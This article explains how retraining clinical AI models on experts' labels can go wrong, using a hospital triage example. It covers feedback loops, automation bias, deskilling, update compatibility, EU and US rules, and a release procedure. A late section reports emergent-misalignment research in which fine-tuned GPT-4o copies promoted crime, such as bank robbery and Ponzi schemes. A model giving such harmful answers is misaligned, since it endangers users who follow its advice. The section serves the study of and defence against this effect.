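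A better test is to examine the cases that the two standards classify differently. Suppose the hospital's new threshold would have made 400 of last year's routine letters urgent. Those patients waited, so their records show whether they came to harm. If two of them suffered harm that an earlier appointment could have prevented, the new standard would require about 200 extra urgent appointments for each patient it might have protected. The department can then decide whether that is worthwhile before training a model to apply the new threshold to every letter.

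## When experts have already seen the model's answer

Specialists' standards can also shift because they read the model's suggestions. At the invented hospital, the model marks each letter urgent or routine before a specialist opens it. The specialist accepts or changes the mark, the hospital's system stores the result as the specialist's decision, and engineers train the next model on it, which creates a feedback loop. If the model marks the headache letter routine and a busy specialist lets that stand, the next model learns that such letters are routine from what looks like an expert's judgment.

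### How errors build up

Let *e* be the share of letters the current model gets wrong, *a* the share of its answers that specialists simply adopt, *u* the specialists' error rate when they decide unaided, and *d* the error that each round of training adds, for example because the model fits the labels imperfectly. The next model's error is then

$$e_{\text{next}} = a\,e + (1-a)\,u + d$$

Suppose *u* is 5%, *d* is 1% and the first model is wrong 5% of the time. If specialists adopt 90% of its answers, the error rises to 6%, then 6.9%, then 7.7%. It stops rising when one round no longer changes it, which happens at

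$$e^* = u + \frac{d}{1-a}$$

| Share adopted (*a*) | Error settles at | Agreement in the hospital's records | Agreement with unaided specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 98% | 82% |

The agreement figures depend on the assumption that the model and the specialists err independently. The model with the most errors agrees with the specialists most often, because most of their labels are its own answers. If specialists adopted all of the model's answers, the error would grow by one point every round without leveling off.

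Adoption by itself slows the correction of errors but doesn't create them. When *d* is zero, the error returns to 5% from any starting point, as long as specialists reject some answers. A model that starts at 20% closes half the gap in one quarter if *a* is 0.5, but needs about seven quarters if *a* is 0.9. If training smooths out the specialists' random lapses, *d* is negative, and the loop multiplies that gain too.

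The formula is crude in two ways. It assumes specialists are equally likely to adopt right and wrong answers, but the harm depends on how often they adopt wrong ones. It also assumes the model reproduces every error in its labels, which is more accurate for errors that specialists share than for random ones.

### When the model's mistakes become labels

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, which makes the wrong prediction look correct.

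They simulated this with a model that predicts death within 48 hours, which they updated every year on about two decades of hospital records. In the main runs, they recorded every false alarm as a death, which corresponds to an *a* of 1 for that kind of error. The models got worse over successive updates, but could appear stable or even improving when tested against the corrupted labels.

Some design choices slowed the decline. When the first model raised false alarms for 20% of surviving patients, a simple weighted formula deteriorated far less than a four-layer network, which had enough capacity to memorise the false labels. In a similar simulation on income data, frequent updates did extra harm only if each update discarded the older records. This is another reason for the hospital to keep its old letters, especially those from before it had a model.

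Finding the corrupted labels afterwards was difficult. On a set of credit records, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried beat chance. Correcting errors as they arose worked better. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate held up better when half of its errors were kept out of the labels than a model with a 10% rate did when all of its errors reached them. The corrections were made at random, so they included some of the model's confident mistakes, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

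### When the model's successes corrupt the outcomes

A model's correct predictions can also damage the data used to retrain it. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate models in use. Successful treatment hides the danger, as it does for patients whom steroids save from blindness. If doctors save a patient whom the model flagged, the next model learns that the patient's measurements are less dangerous than they are.

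According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its original specificity after one retraining. In the preprint's main example, where the model had to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Specificity fell this much even though the simulated doctors had prevented death in only 5% of the cases the model correctly flagged. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be at low risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a reassuring score, so successful treatment may not explain the whole loss.

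Losses in practice may be smaller than the 9.5% drop in AUROC in the preprint's example. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted patient deterioration on the wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome, then simulated retraining with rates in the range they found. For CHARTwatch, contamination lowered AUROC by less than 2% per retraining, but the losses added up over time.

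The two mechanisms affect different labels. Successful treatment distorts outcomes but mostly leaves experts' decisions intact. Those decisions can be unreliable for a different reason, because an expert who rated a case "urgent" may have taken that rating from the model.

### How people label when they see a suggestion

Researchers can measure *a*, which varies with the person and the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

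| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

If readers adopt a share *a* of suggestions and otherwise judge for themselves, the difference between the two columns equals *a*. By this measure, experience reduced adoption from about 0.6 to 0.37. The system was fake and wrong unusually often, so a real one might produce different figures.

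Training experts to use AI doesn't remove the effect either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those who got advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse. Patel, in a newsletter, reports scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice.

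Showing experts a model's suggestions can save a lot of time. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 17 clinical research staff extract the side effects of cancer drugs from 20 patient notes, some of which an AI had already labeled. With the labels, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. Agreement between staff on the severity of current side effects, measured by alpha, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Their accuracy on severity rose only from 76.3% to 80.9%, which could be chance, but they became clearly more accurate about whether the drug had caused the side effect.

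When staff saw suggestions, they agreed closely but still got about a fifth of the severity grades wrong, so they must have shared many of their mistakes. Gallifant and colleagues say their study can't separate a gain in consistency from complacency. The difference matters for training because shared errors don't average out.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers tagged excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination. Seeing GPT-4's suggested tags saved the workers no time, but it changed which tags they chose. When workers couldn't see the suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's tags were also chosen by a majority of workers. When they could, the figure was 81–87%. One tag, for people who based their decision on data, went from 4 of 200 excerpts to 19.

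Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced, although its answers were the same. A hospital that tests a new model on letters whose labels the old model influenced could inflate the new model's score in the same way. Labeling was a matter of interpretation and the workers weren't specialists, so experts on a clearer task would probably be influenced less.

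Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts. The errors that remain after review are therefore the ones that need the most expertise to see, and the next model learns them.

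Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer values and let more wrong ones through. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If the hospital's specialists can accept a suggestion with one click but must write a reason to change it, the software raises *a*.

### Whether experts lose skill

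The worked example holds *u* fixed, but experts who rely on a model may get worse at deciding without it. If *u* rose from 5% to 8%, the settled error would rise by three percentage points at every level of adoption.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

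The study compared results over time and was not a randomized trial, so something other than AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* notes that all the doctors were experienced, so the study can't show what happens to people who learn the job using AI.

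A prospective study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection did not decline over the long term, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven in colonoscopy, and findings about spotting growths in moving images may not apply well to reading referral letters. The hospital can check its own specialists by having them relabel, without the model's suggestions, anchor letters that they labelled before the model arrived. If they now miss emergencies that they used to catch, either their skill or their standard has changed.

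### Labels and records that AI wrote

A feedback loop can form even if an organisation never shows anyone its model's answers. A hired expert who works from home can paste a case into a chatbot and submit the reply. The organisation pays expert rates for a label that contains the chatbot's errors, and records it as unaided work. The label doesn't show whether the expert checked the answer carefully or not at all.

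A buyer can test whether labellers are copying a chatbot by giving them cases that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose the hospital has 40 such letters, and its own specialists, working under supervision, get 36 right. A hired labeller who copies a chatbot would get almost none right, and one who copies half the time would get about 18. A low score could also mean the labeller lacks skill, so the hospital should check whether the wrong answers match the chatbot's. Paying for fewer, slower labels would also reduce the temptation to copy.

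Ordinary records are changing too. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 31.5% for the share of American hospitals that had deployed generative AI by 2024. To test what happens when models learn from text that earlier models wrote, they fine-tuned a model on real medical text, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that output alone, and repeated this for four generations.

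The vocabulary of generated radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample. Another model wrote reports from real chest X-rays but learned only from its predecessor's reports. The share of its reports that gave false reassurance about a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the paper's other figures conflict. In one analysis, this model's detection of collapsed lungs falls to 30%, but in another it reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

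Few hospitals would build the loop in this experiment. Every generation learned only from machine-written text, no doctor corrected that text before training, and the original records were dropped after the first round. In the worked example, this corresponds to an *a* of 1 with no specialists. Two physicians edited 100 of the generated discharge summaries to measure their quality, but the edits weren't used for training. They rewrote 57% of the text in the first generation and about 88% in the last two. Doctors who had to rewrite that much would probably stop using the system long before a fourth generation.

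The experiments with mixed data are closer to practice. Replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the machine-written reports with real ones slowed the decline, and higher shares slowed it more. Adding more machine-written text didn't prevent it. The study is good evidence that rare findings disappear early and that real records protect against this. A hospital can't use it to predict how fast its own records will deteriorate, because that depends on how carefully its doctors edit.

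*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied the milder case in which a model's outputs join a larger pool of data. It found that retraining could make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. Models whose outputs matched the proportions in their training data were more stable. This gives the hospital a reason to watch the share of letters that the model marks urgent. If specialists call 20% of one kind of letter urgent but the model always answers "routine", the share recorded as urgent will drift towards zero.

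### Keeping some labels independent

The most useful safeguard is to have specialists decide a random share of letters without seeing the model's suggestion. Engineers can then compare the model's answers with independent judgments, and the model's suggestions influence fewer of the labels used to retrain it. The table continues the example in which specialists adopt 90% of the suggestions they see, and assumes that engineers weight all labels equally in training.

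| Share of letters decided unaided | Error settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| 5% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 8.6% |

Even a small share of letters handled without the model helps when adoption is high. These letters have to be chosen at random, because specialists who could choose when to switch the model off would probably do so for letters they already found suspicious. The sample also shows how misleading the ordinary records are. With 300 unaided letters in a quarter, the hospital could easily tell 82% agreement from the 98% in its records.

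For all other letters, the system should store the model's version, its answer, any draft text, and whether the specialist opened the model's output before deciding. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking when predictions influence decisions, since most remedies depend on knowing this. Engineers can then give adopted answers less weight than independent ones. They shouldn't train only on the answers that specialists changed, because a new model trained only on its predecessor's mistakes could learn to reverse correct answers.

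Removing contaminated cases has a similar drawback. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, the best remedy was to drop every case the model had flagged, but the next model then gets no new examples of the emergencies the current one detects. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction didn't restore the lost specificity.

A third safeguard is to withhold the model's answer until the specialist has committed to their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, used this order, and the model still found examples that people had missed. The hospital's patients would also still benefit from a second opinion. If specialists first disagree with the model on 50 letters and then switch to its answer on 40 of them, the hospital has a direct estimate of how strongly suggestions sway them.

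Having specialists answer before they see the model's answer loses most of the time that suggestions save, so the hospital might do this only for the random sample and for letters where a mistake would be serious. Specialists may also give a careless first answer if they know that the model's will follow. Warnings about the model's reliability take less time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other models, reasoned significantly better.

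When a specialist changes an answer after seeing the model's, the hospital should store both the original and the revised answer. The original is independent of the model, but the revision may be more accurate if the specialist had overlooked a symptom such as jaw pain until seeing the model's answer. A colleague who hasn't seen either answer before can choose which one becomes the label.

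## Testing and approving a retrained model

The hospital can also test the next version of the model on the letters that specialists decide without the model's suggestion. Before that version handles any patient's letter, the hospital has to decide what result would be good enough.

### What "as good as the experts" can mean

Saying that a retrained model performs as well as the experts can mean at least three things. The model might match a reference standard as often as the experts do, agree with the experts as often as they agree with one another, or lead to outcomes as good as theirs.

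A reference standard has to rest on more than one expert's opinion. For tasks on which pathologists often disagree, Yousef, Attia and colleagues suggest using a consensus of several experts, further laboratory tests, or the patient's later outcome (*High Time for Pathology AI*, 2026). Agreement between experts is easier to use as a benchmark because it requires only two experts' labels for the same cases, but a model can match that level of agreement and still miss most emergencies.

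Suppose 20 of 1,000 letters describe emergencies, as follow-up later confirms. Two specialists sort all the letters. Each catches 18 emergencies but misses a different two. Each also marks 30 of the other letters urgent, with only five in common. In total, they disagree on 54 letters.

| Compared with either specialist | Agreement | Kappa | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other specialist | 94.6% | 0.41 | 18 of 20 |
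| A model that marks every letter routine | 95.2% | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| A retrained model | 96.5% | 0.55 | 8 of 20 |

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, reveals the failure of the model that marks everything routine, but not that of the retrained model. The retrained model marks 25 non-emergencies urgent, and each specialist had also marked 15 of those urgent. It therefore disagrees with each specialist on only 25 non-emergencies, while the specialists disagree with each other on 50. This smaller disagreement outweighs the ten emergencies that the model misses and each specialist catches.

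The hospital therefore needs to set a separate minimum for the share of emergencies the model catches, and to test the model on enough emergencies to tell whether it meets that minimum. If the model catches 18 of 20, its true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to 85–93%, but to test on that many, the hospital would have to add emergencies from earlier years to the test set.

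Yousef and colleagues warn that a test set with extra emergencies gives misleading figures for false alarms. If a model catches 90% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 3% of other letters, 97% of its alerts are correct when half the letters are emergencies, but only 38% of its alerts are correct when 2% of the letters are emergencies.

Outcomes are the hardest benchmark because they depend on what people do with the model's answers. Yousef and colleagues describe an experiment in which three pathologists checked 167 slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Their average sensitivity was 81.2% without AI and 93.2% with it, but with so few pathologists the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). Even a clear difference would not have shown that patients did better, which only a trial in live use can measure.

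### Updates that are better on average but worse for users

Suppose the old version sorts 900 of 1,000 letters correctly and the new one sorts 920. The new version corrects 65 of the old one's mistakes but makes 45 mistakes on letters the old version got right.

Suppose the specialists have learned which kinds of letter the old version gets wrong. They check those letters and accept the model's answers on the rest, so they catch all 100 of its mistakes. If they keep doing this after the update, they miss the 45 new mistakes. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the accuracy of the final decisions has fallen from 100% to 95.5%. Real specialists never know a model's weaknesses this exactly, so the loss would be smaller, but it would have the same cause.

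Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, introduced a way to measure this problem. Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with 11 patients. The old model classifies nine correctly and the new model ten. The new model corrects both of the old mistakes but gets one of the original nine wrong, so its compatibility is 8/9, or 0.89. The hospital's update has a compatibility of 855/900, or 0.95.

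The measure depends on the cut-off that turns a risk score into a decision, so Ötles and colleagues also compare how the models rank patients. Their example has 30 pairs in which one patient has the condition and the other doesn't. The old model ranks 26 pairs correctly. The new one ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of the original 26, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods produced incompatible updates in three high-stakes fields, and proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective. Ötles and colleagues used a similar approach for rankings on intensive-care records and raised compatibility by 0.019, with no significant loss of accuracy. A copy of the old model would get a compatibility score of 1 but correct nothing, so the hospital should also count corrected mistakes and judge both versions by current labels.

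Even routine retraining changes some answers. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used records from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes to train a model to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They split the records into six periods and retrained the model after each. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive versions, though some of those flips will have been corrections. Among people from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households.

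The study also supports keeping old cases in the training data. AUROC averaged 0.64–0.65 after retraining on all earlier records or a random subset of them. Retraining on the latest period alone gave 0.60–0.61, about the same as not retraining (0.59–0.62). None of these models predicted well, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

Some decisions would flip after retraining even without new data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained repeatedly on the same records ranked high-risk patients in significantly different orders. The hospital can measure this effect by training the new version twice on the same data. If the two copies differ on 3% of letters, a 4% difference from the old version is mostly noise.

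### Patients who lose out when a model gains information

Adding a new kind of data to a model can harm patients who don't have that data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update on 78,475 emergency department visits. The old model predicted hospital admission from facts such as age and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by three hours after arrival. Each version put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

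| Version | Share of admitted patients without results on the list | Share of all admitted patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Updated, with separate cut-offs | 18.7% | 38.1% |

The updated model had learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who are less ill, which made its estimates for untested patients more accurate on average. It predicted that 26.7% of them would be admitted, while the retrained model predicted 33.9%, and 22.7% actually were. But it was no better at ranking untested patients against each other, and it moved tested patients ahead of them. At a second hospital, the share of admitted patients without results on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

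Training for compatibility recovered only part of the loss, raising the 4.2% to 11.3%. Separate cut-offs for patients with and without results recovered nearly all of it, with almost no loss in overall performance, but they didn't help everyone equally. At the first hospital, the list made with these cut-offs included 11.7% of admitted Black patients without results, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

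This is strong evidence of a risk that average scores hide, since Siddappa and colleagues wrote down their main predictions in advance and confirmed them at both hospitals. It doesn't show that anyone would have been harmed, because doctors may notice a sick patient without an alert. If the referral model starts using blood results, the hospital should test it separately on letters that don't include them.

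### Whether users need to know why the answers changed

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls one consequence of retraining "update opacity", meaning that experts can't tell why the current version of a model answers a case differently from an earlier version.

Hatherley argues that updating a model can be risky even when it improves the model. People learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience out of date. A doctor who doesn't know why the model's answer changed can't tell whether the change is a correction or a new mistake, and may accept the new answer just because it is newer. The usual tools for explaining AI decisions don't help, because they describe only the current version.

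One reply is that users don't need the reasons if thorough tests show that the new version is reliable and somebody tells them about the change. Hatherley answers that tests of a model alone don't measure how well people perform with it. Notices describe general changes, which are little help with a particular patient, and frequent notices would overwhelm busy staff.

Another objection is that this holds AI to a double standard, since colleagues change their minds and committees revise guidelines without always explaining why. Hatherley responds that a colleague can answer questions, is less likely to change completely after a small piece of new information, and affects far fewer decisions.

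Hatherley's point about tests is right, but the hospital can address it by testing specialists as they work with the new version. Notices can also be more specific than a list of accuracy figures. The hospital could tell specialists that the new version marks headaches with jaw pain urgent even when eyesight is normal, and show them five examples. This wouldn't explain the model's reasoning, but it would tell them where their old habits no longer apply.

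When the model's answer for a particular letter changes unexpectedly, tests and notices aren't enough to decide what to do about it. The specialist has to read the letter and decide, as specialists did before the hospital had a model. Update opacity therefore matters most where people no longer have the time or skill to judge the letters themselves.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose telling users about a change only when it crosses a threshold the organisation set in advance, with different thresholds for different users. A clinician might hear about a change in how the model handles one group of patients, but not about a routine software upgrade. They leave the thresholds to each organisation, so somebody must still work out which changes affect users' decisions.

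### Testing beyond the retrained task

Retraining a general language model on one task may change its behaviour on others. If the model also drafts replies, it could give harmful advice on other subjects, unlike a model that can only answer "urgent" or "routine".

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and asked the copies 44 questions, mostly on other subjects.

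The copies trained on wrong answers often promoted crime or harm, but those trained on correct answers didn't. One copy, trained only on wrong advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when the researchers asked it for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so a quick check of the training data might miss the more harmful kind. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect.

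The researchers linked a pattern of activity inside the model to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. Training on bad advice apparently taught the model to act like a character who would give such advice.

These experiments used training sets in which every answer was wrong. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90% in sets of 6,000 examples, again with GPT-4o. In finance, health and law, harmful behaviour outside the task became noticeable only when more than about 75% of the answers were wrong. In coding, the share made no difference. The paper's conclusion warns of severe harm from as little as 10% wrong data, but its graphs of behaviour outside the task don't support that. Two of the three authors work for Invisible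 Technologies, which sells training data and so has an interest in the question.

Later experiments fit this pattern. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on harmful advice mixed half and half with ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that another small model, OLMo 3, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from less than 5% before that training.

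The hospital's specialists are wrong far less often than that. Data written by people also rarely caused the effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so ordinary retraining on specialists' replies is unlikely to trigger it. The risk is greater if engineers buy machine-written examples or use a faulty reward. Testing for the effect takes little work. If the new version gives no harmful answer to 300 varied questions, its true rate of harmful answers to such questions is probably below 1%. If the test does find harm, further training may repair the model, since training on 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code.

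### Rules on retraining in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before release. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for future changes in advance. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. As long as the maker keeps to the plan, it can release each new version without another submission. Bilionis and colleagues note that makers report retraining after release for few approved AI devices.

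A plan for the referral model could allow quarterly retraining on specialists' labels, as long as each version catches a minimum share of emergencies. The plan wouldn't cover a version that starts to recommend drugs.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including many medical systems. Five of its articles are directly relevant to retraining.

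| Article | Requirement | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data for training and testing must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Recording who labelled each letter and how specialists settled disputes |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee and override the system, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Letting specialists change a suggestion as easily as they accept it |
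| 15 | Systems that keep learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs | Having specialists decide a random share of letters unaided |
| 43 | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't | Describing the quarterly retraining in the original application |
| 72 | Providers must monitor how the system performs in use | Tracking missed emergencies after each release |

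Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change of purpose always counts as a substantial modification. If the hospital let the model set priorities by itself instead of advising specialists, the model would need a new assessment even if its weights stayed the same. An unplanned change also counts if it affects compliance, for example by altering accuracy or human oversight. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital can't assume the seller remains responsible after local retraining.

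The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those on AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning a release should check the current legal text.

### A release procedure

The hospital could put each new version through five steps, stopping if it fails one:

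1. Run it on fixed held-out letters that include at least 200 emergencies, and on questions outside the task.
2. Compare its answers with those of specialists who decide a random sample of recent letters unaided.
3. Compare it with the old version, letter by letter.
4. Release it in stages.
5. Keep the old version ready, and return to it if results cross a limit set in advance.

Engineers can see whether the model itself has improved by testing each version on the same fixed set of letters, and they can test it on recent letters to see how it would perform now. Recent letters also guard against an inflated score, because if engineers try 20 versions on the fixed set and keep the best one, its score will be partly due to luck.

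In the third step, specialists need to read only the letters on which the two versions differ. In the example with 65 corrections and 45 new mistakes, that is 110 letters, or less than four hours' work at two minutes each. The specialists shouldn't know which version gave which answer. The hospital can then check whether the new mistakes involve mostly one kind of letter, and reject the update if they include emergencies that the old version caught.

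Yousef and colleagues recommend starting a staged release with a silent run, in which the new version processes live cases but nobody sees its answers. If the hospital receives 10,000 letters a quarter and 2% are emergencies, a month-long silent run covers about 67 emergencies. Releasing the new version on 10% of letters for a month would cover only about seven, too few to reveal any but the worst failures. A silent run can't show how specialists respond to the new answers, so the next stage is to give the new version to a few specialists and record how often they accept its mistakes.

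A rollback has to restore the old cut-offs, prompt and input fields along with the weights, because a change to any of them could have caused the problem. Specialists who have got used to the new version also need notice of the rollback. Engineers should use the stored model versions to find the labels that the withdrawn version influenced, so that its mistakes don't return in the next round of training.
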